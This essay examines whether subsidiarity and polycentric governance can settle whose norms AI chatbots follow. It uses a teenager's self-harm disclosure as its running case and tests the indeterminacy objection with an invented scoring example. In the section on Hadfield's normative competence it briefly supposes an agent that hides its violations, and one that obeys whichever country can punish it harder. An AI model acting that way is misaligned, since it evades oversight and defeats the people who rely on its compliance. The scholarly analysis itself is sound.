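# Can Subsidiarity and Polycentric Governance Decide Whose Norms AI Should Follow? The Indeterminacy and Fragmentation Objections

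## What subsidiarity and polycentric governance mean

Subsidiarity and polycentric governance are ideas from political theory about who should hold authority, meaning the power to make a decision that others may not replace with their own. Under subsidiarity, authority belongs by default to the more local body, and a higher one may take over only if it passes a stated test. Under polycentric governance, many bodies hold partial authority, their responsibilities overlap, and no single centre is in charge of all of them. Both are now discussed as possible answers to the question of whose rules and expectations should govern what an AI system says, does or refuses to do.

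A fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that she has been hurting herself and asks it to keep the secret. Her parents, the company that trained the model, the state she lives in and the national government all have a claim to decide what the chatbot may tell her and whether it should alert anyone. So does her school, if she is using a school account, and possibly an international body. Teenagers do take such troubles to chatbots. According to STAT's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), the share of young people who use them for mental health advice rose in a single year from about one in eight to about one in five.

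Several of the candidates have already acted. According to a California Assembly analysis, California bars companion chatbots (products that simulate a friend or partner) from engaging with users unless the operator maintains a protocol to prevent them from producing suicide or self-harm content. New York requires operators to give crisis resources to users who express a wish to harm themselves, and Texas prohibits the use of AI to encourage self-harm, as ABA Journal's *State Regulation* reports. Connecticut has required reasonable efforts to detect signs of self-harm since 1 October 2026, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026). The summary sheet for the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a federal bill, cites reports of the same danger. The Trump administration has asked Congress not to override state laws that protect children from harmful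 chatbots, as MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) notes. All of them want to protect the teenager, but they disagree about who should do it.

### Subsidiarity

In *Subsidiarity*, the philosopher Andreas Follesdal treats subsidiarity as a rebuttable presumption in favor of the more local unit. The principle has three parts, and people who invoke it often have only one in mind.

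Subsidiarity presumes that decisions should stay local, so anyone who wants to centralise a decision has to justify doing so. A legislature that wanted one rule for every family's chatbot would have to give a reason, but parents would not have to justify keeping the decision at home.

An escalation test then determines when a decision moves up. In Follesdal's version, it moves if a more central unit would achieve certain objectives more efficiently or effectively. In other versions, it moves only if the local unit can't cope. Da Silva and Weinstock, in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, observe that most definitions limit the presumption to units capable of addressing the issue. Suppose the teenager's parents are attentive and competent, but only the developer can scan every conversation at three in the morning. The parents keep the decision if the test is capability, but may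 well lose it if the test is better performance.

The remaining part is the duty of higher bodies to help lower ones, which people most easily forget even though it gives subsidiarity its name. The Latin *subsidium* means support or assistance, in particular from reserve troops, as E-International Relations explains. Follesdal finds the same duty in the Confucian philosopher Mencius, for whom the family had to care for those who could not care for themselves, then the community, and only then the ruler. The ruler had to keep taxes low enough that people could still do their own part, and to maintain granaries as a last resort. ITIF, a US technology-policy think tank, proposes something similar in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It wants legislation to give parents simple tools for tailoring a chatbot's features, because what harms one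 child may be valuable to another. Its examples, virtual rewards and similar lures, are less serious than self-harm, but here too the state helps the family make the decision rather than making it for them.

Subsidiarity is an allocative principle, meant to tell us which body should make which decisions. Follesdal mentions a few alternatives. A constitution can list which body handles which subject. It can leave everything it does not mention to the central government, which reverses subsidiarity's presumption in favor of more local bodies. Or it can follow the "all-affected" principle, on which the people a decision affects should be the ones to make it.

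The modern wording comes from *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), a teaching letter by Pope Pius XI. He argued that individualism had destroyed the associations that once stood between the person and the government, so that "only individuals and the State" remained, and the State was overwhelmed by tasks those associations used to perform. His remedy was a rule of justice that forbids assigning to a greater and higher association what lesser ones can do. The letter already contains all three parts of the principle. It sets a presumption in favour of the smaller group, makes the test what that group "can do", and says every social activity ought to "furnish help" to the members of society. Pius XI also conceded, in the same paragraph, that changed conditions had put many tasks beyond small associations, so the principle from the start allowed some tasks to move to larger bodies.

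Six decades later, the European Union (1992) wrote subsidiarity into its founding document, the Maastricht Treaty. Outside its exclusive fields, the European Community could act only where member states could not sufficiently achieve an aim and the Community could achieve it better. Pius XI was thinking of families, trades and professions as well as governments, whereas the treaty divides power only among governments. In *The Limits of Subsidiarity*, the Oxford legal scholar Barber treats these as two principles, the second descended from the first, and thinks subsidiarity should be confined to the second. Barber argues that families and firms look after their own and ignore outsiders, and that the state has to make sure this does no wider harm. A principle that gives the smaller group priority is poorly suited to the relationship between the state and these groups.

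This distinction matters for AI because, if Barber is right, subsidiarity can help decide between Connecticut and Congress but not between parents and a developer. Applying it to the second kind of dispute requires something closer to the Catholic version, including its contested view of how private groups relate to the state.

### Polycentric governance

Polycentric governance grew out of an argument about American cities. By the middle of the twentieth century, a typical metropolitan area contained dozens of towns, counties and special districts, and reformers wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) collected the reformers' descriptions of this arrangement, including "organized chaos" and "crazy-quilt pattern", and called the single dominant government that the reformers preferred "Gargantua". They proposed that many formally independent centres of decision-making might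 still work as a system if they competed, made contracts with each other and had somewhere to resolve their conflicts. Whether they did so in a given city had to be determined by studying that city.

Vincent Ostrom later wrote in *Polycentricity* (1972) that he and his two co-authors had seriously neglected the role of rules in the article. He borrowed a fuller definition from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who seems to have coined the term. On this definition, a polycentric order has many elements that act independently and adjust to one another within a general system of rules. In a monocentric order, by contrast, one office has the final monopoly on making, enforcing and changing the law. Ostrom thought polycentric systems could be efficient only if their units matched the scale of the problems they dealt with, cooperated when it benefited them, and had some arrangement for resolving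 disputes.

Elinor Ostrom extended the idea from city services to shared natural resources. In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, McGinnis (2016) counts her 2009 Nobel lecture, published in 2010, as the concept's second founding statement, after the 1961 article. She studied communities that manage such resources themselves and concluded that they were likely to last only within a wider polycentric system, with several ways of making decisions and settling conflicts at several levels. By this stage, the "centres" included firms, professional bodies, charities and informal groups as well as governments, as long as they made decisions for a definable set of people.

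Despite that breadth, McGinnis does not count every untidy system as polycentric. A strictly federal system, in which each unit sits inside a larger one, up to a single national authority, is fragmented but not fully polycentric, because one body still has the final word. Overlapping agencies that cannot coordinate to any appreciable degree do not qualify either, because they lack the mutual adjustment that polycentricity requires. Federalism is the harder case, since Vincent Ostrom regarded the American constitution of Hamilton and Madison as a polycentric design. The two views are compatible if the test is whether one office has final authority. Madison's scheme passes because it divides power between levels of government and between branches at each level, while McGinnis's strictly federal system does not.

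The legal scholar Urs Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, describes AI governance as polycentric. Norms for AI come from company standards, city rules, national statutes and a Council of Europe treaty, and no single entity has ultimate authority over all of them. Gasser also describes much borrowing and contact among lawmakers, standards bodies and companies, which is some evidence of mutual adjustment. It is unclear whether there is enough to meet McGinnis's stricter definition. Gasser is describing how AI is governed, so the proposal that AI governance *ought* to be polycentric needs a separate argument.

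### Nested and non-nested authorities

Subsidiarity and polycentric governance are independent ideas, though people often mention them together. Subsidiarity ranks levels of authority and starts with the lowest, while polycentric governance need not rank anything. A national legislature could leave every decision about chatbots to families and towns but keep the power to take back any of those decisions. This would respect subsidiarity, but the legislature would still be the only real centre. If three worldwide bodies each wrote a different technical standard for AI and adjusted to one another's work, the arrangement would be polycentric without being local.

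*Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (Hooghe and Marks 2003) describes two ways authorities can fit together. In the first, they are nested. Every citizen lives inside a "Russian Doll" of general-purpose governments, a town within a region within a nation, with exactly one relevant government at each scale. In the second, bodies form around particular tasks, such as choosing a software standard or monitoring the water in one river. Their memberships overlap, and they form and dissolve as demand changes. For example, seven overlapping jurisdictions were involved in public transport around San Francisco in the late 1970s, including four special transit districts, a bridge authority and a division of the city's utilities commission. The political scientist Donald Chisholm, whose study Hooghe and Marks cite, thought this arrangement worked well.

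Subsidiarity is easiest to apply to nested groups, where "more local" has a plain meaning. The teenager's town, state and nation are nested, and her family fits loosely inside the town. The developer doesn't fit because neither it nor Connecticut is part of the other. It has to obey Connecticut's law when it serves customers there, but its choices about the model also affect people who have never voted in Connecticut. It is therefore unclear whether the company or the legislature is more local to the teenager. The company's product is in the conversation with her, while the legislature answers to her parents at elections. One question that Da Silva and Weinstock say a theory of subsidiarity has to settle is whether "closest" means close to the decision or close to the people who live with it.

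### Where AI norms take hold

An AI norm is a rule or expectation about what an AI system should say, do or refuse. Setting a norm means making the system follow it, or making somebody answerable when the system doesn't. Norms can be set at five or more points, and different people control them.

| Point | Who acts there | What it could mean for the teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | From examples and graded answers, the model learns to meet talk of self-harm with concern and the number of a crisis line |
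| Developer policy | The developer | The company's terms forbid businesses that build on the model to switch that response off |
| Deployer instructions | The business or school that offers a product built on the model | A school's homework app carries a standing instruction to send pupils in distress to the counsellor |
| User settings | The teenager or her parents | A parent turns on alerts, or turns the chatbot off at night |
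| Law | Legislatures, regulators, courts | The operator must keep a self-harm protocol or face a penalty |

These points differ in reach. A change in training can alter the model's answers to everyone who uses it, in every country, and an outsider may not be able to tell what changed. A school's instruction affects one product, and a parent's setting affects one child. The later points also depend on the earlier ones, since a parent can turn on an alert only if someone has built it. A statute works indirectly, by giving a developer or deployer a reason to change something at one of the other points. Its effect on the teenager depends on how the developer or deployer chooses to comply.

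Developers also try to shape the law. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found technology companies trying to write state chatbot safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. A company in that position trains the model, writes its policy and helps shape the statute, so the developer's norms and the state's are only partly separate.

So several parties decide what the chatbot may say to the teenager. The developer makes one decision in training, the school makes another in its instructions, and the legislature makes a third when it sets penalties. A useful principle would have to specify who should have final authority over each decision and what should happen when the decisions conflict.

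Critics doubt that either idea can decide whose norms AI should follow. The indeterminacy objection is that subsidiarity supports incompatible answers from the same facts, so the parents, the state and Congress could each cite it in their own favour. The fragmentation objection is that polycentric arrangements divide authority among bodies that do not coordinate, so their rules conflict, no one addresses some harms, and the teenager's parents cannot tell whom to hold responsible.

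## The case for spreading authority over AI behaviour

People who want to spread authority over AI behaviour usually begin by objecting to who holds it now. A few companies choose the training data, write the rules and decide when a model has broken them, and people all over the world live with the results. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, makes this objection in AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025). ("Alignment" means making AI systems act on human values and intentions.) Tang argues that companies publish broad principles, such as being helpful, but interpret and enforce them in private and patch bad behaviour according to their own view of what is acceptable. Tang sees a repeat of the 2010s, when social media platforms wrote global rules and Facebook failed to stem the Myanmar military's disinformation against the Rohingya.

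Myanmar shows how badly a distant company can misjudge a place, but it is an awkward example for localists because the military was far more local than Facebook. Besides pointing to the centre's failures, advocates of spreading authority need to give a reason to think that many authorities would do better, and some account of how they would divide the work.

### Disagreement that lasts

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing … quilt*, reject the assumption behind one possible reply to Tang, that a single standard would be fine if it were the right one. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they speak only for themselves. They think much alignment research rests on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they had enough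 time, information and reasoning ability and were free from bias and coercion. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. If the axiom holds, today's moral disagreements are mistakes, and a wise enough developer could in principle correct for them.

Leibo and colleagues drop the axiom, much as a geometer can drop Euclid's parallel postulate and get a different but consistent geometry. Their evidence is that some disagreements survive more education, information and time to think. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since the axiom is about ideal conditions, which nobody has observed. But the argument for spreading authority doesn't depend on the axiom being false, because the chatbot has to answer the fifteen-year-old tonight, while her parents, her school and the developer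 still disagree.

On this view, societies hold together because they have ways of handling conflict, such as courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. People obey rulings they dislike because they accept the court, fear the police or have always obeyed. Leibo and colleagues therefore want to stop asking how to align AI with human values and ask an older question, "How can we live together?" They judge an AI system by whether its conduct is appropriate to its setting, and call this the appropriateness framework.

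### Who would decide what

Two of the framework's four design principles are contextual grounding and community customisation. Contextual grounding means giving an AI system the information that people use to read a situation, such as the region, the roles of those present or whether it is a holiday. A chatbot that can't tell whether it is in a library or a casino has to follow the library's stricter norms in both. Community customisation lets groups shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.

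Continual adaptation means that a system keeps learning from people's approval and disapproval after its release. People can abuse this, as users of the chatbot Tay did when they organised to teach it offensive language. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, an earlier and much longer statement of the framework, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers should test a newly learned norm before they switch it on.

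The remaining principle is polycentric governance, and the 2024 paper describes how it divides authority. Users adjust their own assistants. Communities and app developers have more influence than users and fit a model to a purpose and an audience. The company that trained the underlying model sets guidelines for everyone who builds on it, and governments set standards for the technology and for the bodies below them. Technically, the models form a tree, in which a company supplies a base model, other developers copy and modify it, and still others modify the copies. The company at the root handles basic safety, ethics and law, and the developers further out handle the rest.

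Leibo and colleagues imagine a single model behind two icons on a phone, one for tech support and one for comedy writing. The model could do either job from either icon. But a user who taps the comedy icon has accepted the norms of comedy, and has little reason to complain if the answer contains a joke.

In the teenager's case, the developer might set the rule that a model never encourages self-harm, while the school chooses whom to alert. But alerting someone could count as either basic safety or a local matter. Leibo and colleagues don't say who decides which it is, and whoever decides holds much of the authority. That would most likely be the company at the root of the tree. By McGinnis's stricter definition, a tree like this may not be polycentric at all unless governments or rival base models constrain that company.

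### A code of conduct that the community writes

Tang would give the local level more authority. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Tang borrows the Shinto idea of a *kami*, the spirit of a particular river or forest, which has no wish to run anywhere else. Tang wants AI systems that each serve one place, practice or group, and wants engineers to build in resource caps, expiry dates, pacts against expansion, and a requirement for new democratic authority before a system's remit is widened. The idea belongs to a set of six principles that Tang developed at Oxford with Caroline Green. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents them as a complement to existing alignment methods, which the institute still considers indispensable.

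Tang's working example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that takes a policy and a piece of text and judges whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI released it in October 2025, having prepared it with ROOST, an initiative that makes open-source tools for online safety. In an answer to readers of *Plurality and 6pack care*, the version of the talk on the forum LessWrong, Tang says that subsidiarity here means "Bring Your Own Policy". OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) and *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describe how to use the model.

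1. The community writes a policy in plain language. It contains an instruction, definitions of the key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the rules, and a few examples close to the line. OpenAI suggests 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments), which is a page or so, and warns against words like "usually".
2. The community's software sends the model the policy together with the text to be judged.
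3. The model reasons through the policy and returns a verdict, for example 1 for a violation and 0 for none. It can also name the rule it applied and give a short rationale.
4. The community decides what to do with the verdict. It might delete a post, send it to a human moderator or do nothing.
5. If the verdicts look wrong, the community edits the policy and tries again.

Engineers train a traditional classifier on thousands of labelled examples. The policy itself is not part of the classifier's input, so they have to retrain it when the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum that wants to catch talk of cheating can write down what it means by cheating and use the model without training it first. The teenager's school could write a policy that separates a pupil in distress from one writing an essay about a novel in which someone dies by suicide, and send only the first to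 the counsellor.

This does move some authority to the school. Anyone can download and modify the model, and ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* points out that nobody can withdraw it. OpenAI therefore could not overrule the school's policy.

Still, the model does less than Tang's description suggests, because it only labels text. The school could use the labels to block a chatbot's answers, but they would not change what the chatbot had learned in training. OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, which matters when screening for self-harm. Tang refers to a community, but according to OpenAI's announcement it is the developer who "always decides what policy to use", and the software does not check whether pupils or parents had any say.

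### Institutions that an AI can consult

However carefully a community writes its policy, cases will come up that the policy doesn't cover. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, centres her approach on this problem. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which builds on her work with the political scientist Barry Weingast, compares an AI agent's instructions to a contract. Contracts always have gaps, which people fill by looking to the surrounding laws and customs. Laws and customs have gaps too, so societies maintain courts, legislatures and less formal bodies that can give an authoritative answer. The essay calls these bodies "classification institutions" because they sort conduct into acceptable and punishable. Ordinary people do much of the enforcement by criticising offenders or refusing to deal with them.

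Suppose an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, with instructions about price, quality and reliability. A local official asks it to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. Another supplier's salesperson sends emails that disparage a racial group. The instructions cover neither case, and communities would disagree about the second. Some would want the agent to choose another supplier, while others would say a salesperson's opinions have no bearing on a commercial decision, so an agent that gave the same answer everywhere would be wrong in some communities.

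According to the essay, the agent needs "normative competence", which is the ability to notice disapproval, work out which action caused it and adjust. The essay defines this formally, using θ for a community's normative environment, meaning which actions it classes as punishable and how its members respond to violations. The agent does not know θ, so it assigns probabilities to the environments it might be in and updates them as it sees how people react. It is ε-competent if, averaged over those environments, its results are at most ε worse than those of an agent that knew θ from the start. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be punished, ε cannot shrink to zero.

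An agent that hides its violations well can still be competent in this sense. The essay therefore adds a measure of compliance, "sanction regret", which counts the punishable actions an agent takes beyond those of a member who follows the community's established pattern. Later actions get less weight, and actions count whether or not anyone would have punished them.

Agents also need standards to consult, so the essay proposes "Model Specification Institutions". Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write the standards, produce training examples, and answer agents' questions as they arose, sometimes with a prediction of what a jury would say. Democratic procedures would determine who sat on these bodies, and AI developers would have no say. A retailers' association could set up an institution for members who chose to join, and a state could run one for questions of law.

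The essay also calls for agents to help with enforcement, for instance by refusing to trade with a firm that ignores court orders. Leibo and colleagues are more wary of machines that discipline people. They accept that an AI teacher might reprimand a disruptive child, but consider a law requiring chatbots to correct rude users "relatively dystopian".

### Why many authorities might do better

These proposals share three arguments, about local knowledge, legitimacy and variety. Their agreement is less impressive than it would be if the proposals were independent, because Leibo and colleagues credit Hadfield with a critical part in most of the ideas in their 2024 paper.

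Distant rule-makers often don't know what local conduct means. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which drag queens' posts got high toxicity scores because they contained words that are insults elsewhere but affectionate among drag queens. They also cite evidence that people who share a writer's social identity judge the toxicity of that writer's posts more accurately. AI Frontiers reproduces a finding that the values in GPT's answers are less like those of local people the further a country's culture is from that of the United States. These findings suggest that central systems get local norms wrong, but they don't show that the centre has to give up control, because a developer could consult local people or give its model more context and still keep the final say. Contextual grounding alone would leave the final say with the developer.

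The argument from legitimacy concerns who decides as well as what they know. Every decision about a shared AI system leaves some people with a result they didn't want, and Leibo and colleagues worry about keeping those people engaged in society. They are more likely to tolerate a decision if they accept how it was made.

Tang's main evidence comes from Taiwan in 2024, when scammers were advertising with AI-generated likenesses of celebrities. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random citizens, and a representative group of 447 people deliberated online in groups of about ten. Their proposals included digital signatures for advertisements and platform liability for victims' losses. According to Tang, the package had more than 85 per cent support across party lines, and new law followed within months. Tang reports that the scam advertisements were gone by 2025. This record is impressive,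 even allowing for Tang's role in running the programme. But a national parliament imposed one rule on the whole country, so the case is good evidence for consulting citizens but little evidence about whether smaller units should decide.

Finally, variety lets people learn. If communities try different norms, most failures stay small and others can copy what works. Leibo and colleagues add an idea from Charles Tiebout, who co-wrote the 1961 article on metropolitan government: people can "vote with their feet" by moving to the community whose rules suit them. They admit this may fail when people's friends are all in the community they would have to leave. Tang would use law to make leaving easier, and points to Utah's Digital Choice Act, which requires social media platforms to let users take their connections to another service. Neither moving nor such a law helps a pupil who has to use the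 school's app. In Hadfield's approach, the learning happens mostly over time within one society, as legislatures and courts revise old norms, for example by making seat belts compulsory, without upsetting the whole order.

### When norms collide

Communities interact, and their norms can conflict. Leibo and colleagues discuss a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They give no rule for who should win and leave the matter to courts, legislatures and compromise. Their 2024 paper is a little more specific about AI. In their view, people may set up their own assistants to use slurs in private, but once an assistant talks to somebody else, the group's norms apply. They think there is no single answer to whether the company behind a base model may stop an extremist network from making its chatbot deny the Holocaust, because that depends on the circumstances and the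 law. They also don't say whose norms apply when assistants from two different communities deal with each other with no common group.

Under Tang's escalation test, a national AI system should step in only when a city "truly cannot solve" a problem itself, not merely when the nation would do the job better. Between equals, Tang relies on federation, in which systems agree on rules for dealing with one another, as countries do for trade. *Plurality and 6pack care* adds that larger systems may bring the parties together temporarily but may not set permanent policy, and that everyone keeps the right to contest, audit and leave.

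One reader asked whether other communities could intervene in, or cut off supplies to, a community whose AI had persuaded its members to maximise suffering. Tang's two principles don't settle this, because the community doesn't think it is failing to solve any problem and has no reason to join a federation that would restrain it. Tang also doesn't say who decides that a city has failed.

The norms gpt-oss-safeguard applies depend on who writes its policy. OpenAI tells policy authors to state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, which resolves conflicts within a single policy. Two forums with opposite policies will get opposite verdicts on the same post. That is harmless as long as each forum controls only its own pages, but the model has no way to rank the forums if they need a common decision.

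The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the clearest answer, at least for groups within one society. An overarching institution decides which questions each group may settle for itself. Under the US Constitution, for example, a religious group may shun members who dress immodestly but may not physically abuse children. This makes Hadfield's approach the least polycentric of the proposals, because it depends on a body whose classifications the whole society shares. There is often no such body between societies, and the essay has no rule for that case. It mentions an agent that must decide whether to buy from a country the government has just labelled anti-American. Institutions in the two countries could well give that agent opposite instructions, and if it were competent but not compliant, it would presumably obey whichever country could punish it harder.

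## The objection that subsidiarity supports opposite conclusions

The indeterminacy objection holds that two people can agree on all the facts of a single case, both apply subsidiarity competently, and still reach opposite conclusions about who should decide. Subsidiarity has sent some decisions down to towns and others up to international courts, but that alone is no objection to it, because a principle with a test built into it should give different answers when the facts differ.

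If the objection is right, it weakens proposals such as Tang's, which use subsidiarity to determine when a city's AI system must give way to a national one. Defenders of subsidiarity already concede part of the objection. Follesdal (2016) noted that theories of subsidiarity all presume that authority belongs at more local levels but differ on important details. Any of four details can change the answer: which groups count as units, what makes one of them "closest", which escalation test applies, and what everyone is trying to achieve.

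### The four open terms

Which body is most local depends on which bodies are candidates, and Pius XI's principle and the Maastricht Treaty's differ on that. *Subsidiarity, States, and Intermediate Groups* calls the treaty's version, which is about governments, the constitutional approach. It calls Pius XI's version, which also covers groups such as churches, unions and universities, the intermediary approach. A lawyer trained in the constitutional approach would compare the teenager's town with her state and her country, and might never consider her family or her school.

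People's choice of units often reflects their own interests. Johannes Althusius, an early theorist of subsidiarity, was an official in Emden, a Calvinist city in a Lutheran province of a Catholic empire. He wanted to protect the city from the authorities above it, and his units included cities, along with families, guilds and provinces. Follesdal gives the harsher example of Aristotle's city, which was a community of households. In Aristotle's defence of it, women, slaves and artisans served the happiness of other people. A local unit can still represent only some of its members. The teenager also belongs to a household, and the people who run it may be the ones she wants to keep her secret from.

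"Closest" is no easier to define. Physical distance rarely matters for software, so people measure closeness by legal rank, by knowledge of those involved, or by how much a decision affects them. *Theorizing subsidiarity* challenges the common assumption that the principle divides tasks between "higher" and "lower" levels, because those words presuppose a picture of how society is organised. Some definitions favour whichever body represents the people "most affected". In the teenager's case, those people seem to be the girl and her parents. But a rule that chatbots must alert parents affects every teenager who uses the product, including some who would stop confiding in it once they heard about the alerts. Teenagers who use it live all over the world, and no single body represents them.

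Even when people agree on an escalation test, the result can depend on who applies it. In *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?*, Conwill, Levis Scheirer and Scheirer (2025) took subsidiarity to allow control from above only when necessary. They monitored the data flows of everyday technologies to find the level at which each was controlled, and interviewed ordinary users about the level they thought necessary. They found that chat platforms such as Slack and Discord violated subsidiarity the most. Users are a sensible group to ask, but a platform's security team would probably have judged necessity differently, and the study might then have found different violations.

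The choice of aims matters as much as the choice of test, because one body can be better than another only at achieving a particular aim. Some scholars trace the low levels of public welfare in parts of East Asia to the same Confucian tradition that obliged rulers to maintain granaries for the destitute. Follesdal adds that this holds at least where governments choose to cite that heritage in their defence. A government that mainly wants families to take responsibility can cite Mencius, and so can one that mainly wants nobody to go hungry. Likewise, people who agree that a chatbot should protect the teenager might mean preventing self-harm, keeping her parents informed, or preserving one place where she can talk freely. A developer that scans every conversation may be best at preventing self-harm, but the scanning could end the privacy that led her to talk.

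### An invented example

Suppose a city, a nation and an international body could each set the rule on whether AI systems may produce fake videos of politicians. The invented scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well each body's rule would fit local values (about satire, for instance) and how well it would stop harm that crosses borders.

| Body | Fit with local values | Stopping cross-border harm | Average with equal weights |
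|---|---|---|---|
| City | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Nation | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| International body | 40 | 80 | 60 |

All sides accept these numbers. If the test is adequacy, the decision stays with the most local body that averages at least 50, which is the city. If the test is best performance, the decision goes to the international body. If a body must score at least 50 on each aim separately, only the nation passes, because the city fails on cross-border harm and the international body fails on local values.

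Small changes within a single test also move the decision. If the pass mark for the average rises from 50 to 51, the nation replaces the city, and at 56 the international body replaces the nation. The weights matter just as much. Let *w* be the share of the weight that goes to local values. The weighted scores are then:

- City: 80*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 + 60*w*
- Nation: 60*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 + 10*w*
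- International body: 40*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 − 40*w*

All three scores equal 56 when *w* is 0.6. The international body scores highest when *w* is lower, and the city does when it is higher. Someone who gives local values 59 per cent of the weight would therefore assign the decision to the international body, while someone who gives them 61 per cent would assign it to the city.

A defender of subsidiarity could object that choosing whichever body performs best ignores the presumption in favour of the city. Perhaps a higher body should have to win by a clear margin. With equal weights, the international body leads the city by 10 points, so a required margin of 8 would give it the decision. But the nation leads the city by only 5, and the international body leads the nation by only 5, so if authority has to move up one level at a time, the same margin keeps it in the city. The presumption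 therefore needs a specific margin and a rule for which bodies to compare, and the usual statements of the principle include neither.

The example was constructed so that the averages are close and the two aims favor different levels. If the city had scored 90 on both aims and the others had scored lower, every test would have left the decision with the city. So subsidiarity does settle some cases. The problem arises when smaller bodies do better on one aim and larger bodies on another. This is probably common for AI norms, because local people know what conduct means locally, while the same model runs everywhere.

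### Protecting the group or protecting the person

Theories of subsidiarity fill in the open terms differently. Follesdal sorts them by six justifications: immunity, non-domination (nobody should live under another's arbitrary power), freedom, efficiency, perfectionist justice (institutions should help people to live well) and legitimacy. The list runs roughly from theories that protect local units against interference to theories that promote the interests of the people inside them. All six ultimately justify authority by what it does for individuals, but they disagree about whether leaving the local unit alone is a good way to benefit those individuals.

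Immunity-protecting theories address only the danger that outside bodies will dominate people. In Follesdal's phrase, they lack "quality control" over how local authorities treat individuals, and they also leave out whether some units are unfairly poorer than others. Person-promoting theories take into account how the local unit treats people. Follesdal finds them easier to justify but observes that they offer weaker support for subsidiarity. Once bad treatment by the local unit counts as a reason to intervene, the presumption in the unit's favour is easier to rebut.

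Suppose the teenager is hurting herself because of something her parents do. On an immunity-protecting theory, the parents keep control of the chatbot's alerts, because taking it away would interfere in the family. A person-promoting theory could allow the alert to go to a school counsellor instead.

Follesdal illustrates the contrast with two regional systems of human rights. Under the Human Rights Declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), governments are to consider rights in the light of different political, cultural and religious backgrounds. The European Court of Human Rights leaves states some discretion in how they apply the rights in its convention, a doctrine called the margin of appreciation. Both arrangements defer to states and fit some version of subsidiarity, but they give very different priority to human rights and to sovereignty. Follesdal concludes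 that subsidiarity alone cannot guide the choice between them.

Some defenders of the ASEAN declaration argue that its clause about backgrounds is simply a margin of appreciation. The wording may be similar, but in Europe an independent court decides how much discretion a government gets and can rule against it. ASEAN has no human rights court, so in practice each government decides for itself how much discretion it has and whether it has exceeded it.

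An independent court does not protect the principle from this use either. Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Subsidiarity in the Service of Authoritarianism* (2025) summarises the legal scholar Thomas Hochmann's study of opinions by the European court's Turkish judge. Hochmann argues that her opinions illustrate how autocratic governments can exploit legal formalism, and that such governments can use subsidiarity to avoid accountability. This is a hostile reading of one judge by a critic of the court's growing reliance on the principle. But it concerns one court applying one convention, so it bears more directly on the indeterminacy objection than a comparison of two continents does. A government could also appeal to subsidiarity to defend a national chatbot that refuses to discuss the opposition, arguing that outsiders should respect local norms.

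### Who chooses the test

Another objection is that subsidiarity is circular because it assumes what it has to prove. Its appeal is that local bodies make their own decisions. But applying it requires a standard for which decisions should be local, and advocates tend to treat that standard as politically neutral, even though the local body may have had no part in choosing it. In the invented example, the city council might think it is coping well enough with fake videos. National officials who apply a test of best performance would take the decision away from the council, and could truthfully say they had followed subsidiarity.

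The remedy proposed alongside this charge is to make the standard itself part of democratic politics. Citizens would argue about the criteria for moving power up or down and could revisit them later. They might well hand some tasks to a larger body, but would keep their say over the criteria. Deem also accepts disagreement about subsidiarity. In a doctoral thesis on what the term means to citizens in Australia, Deem found that its meaning varies and suggests that reformers should embrace the differences as a guide to what citizens value.

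This remedy is attractive inside a country that already has a shared political process. Without one, it is unclear which citizens should choose. Voters in the city might prefer a test of adequacy, and voters in the nation a test of best performance. Deciding which vote counts would require already knowing where authority belongs. Other ways of dividing power have the same problem, since even a constitution that lists who does what needs someone with the authority to adopt it. The circularity therefore gives little reason to prefer a rival principle, though it does justify distrusting anyone who presents subsidiarity as neutral between local and central power.

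### The answer that subsidiarity has two sides

Catholic writers have long known that people use subsidiarity to argue in both directions, and many regard this as a misunderstanding of the principle. A parent can consistently let a child tie her own shoes and grab her before she runs into the road. E-International Relations distinguishes negative subsidiarity, which prohibits unnecessary action at a higher level, from positive subsidiarity, which prescribes higher-level action when smaller units cannot achieve certain ends on their own.

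Religion & Liberty Online's *No size or space in subsidiarity* reproduces a stronger version from the philosopher Brandon Watson's response to the theologian Meghan Clark. Clark rejects the idea that smaller is always better and prefers to say that decisions belong at "the lowest level possible and the highest level necessary". Watson thinks this is a fair approximation only if the two phrases refer to the same level. He treats size and level as side issues and thinks subsidiarity is about actively helping people flourish through the institutions that make flourishing possible. That usually favours smaller organisations, but it may require larger ones to step in, and it may require people to create larger ones for that purpose.

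The Martens Centre's *Subsidiarity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a reflection on Catholic teaching about AI, makes a similar argument from a Christian-democratic standpoint. It treats subsidiarity as more than decentralisation, with the goal of participation rather than fragmentation. On this view, Christian democrats should resist excessive concentration in both the state and the market.

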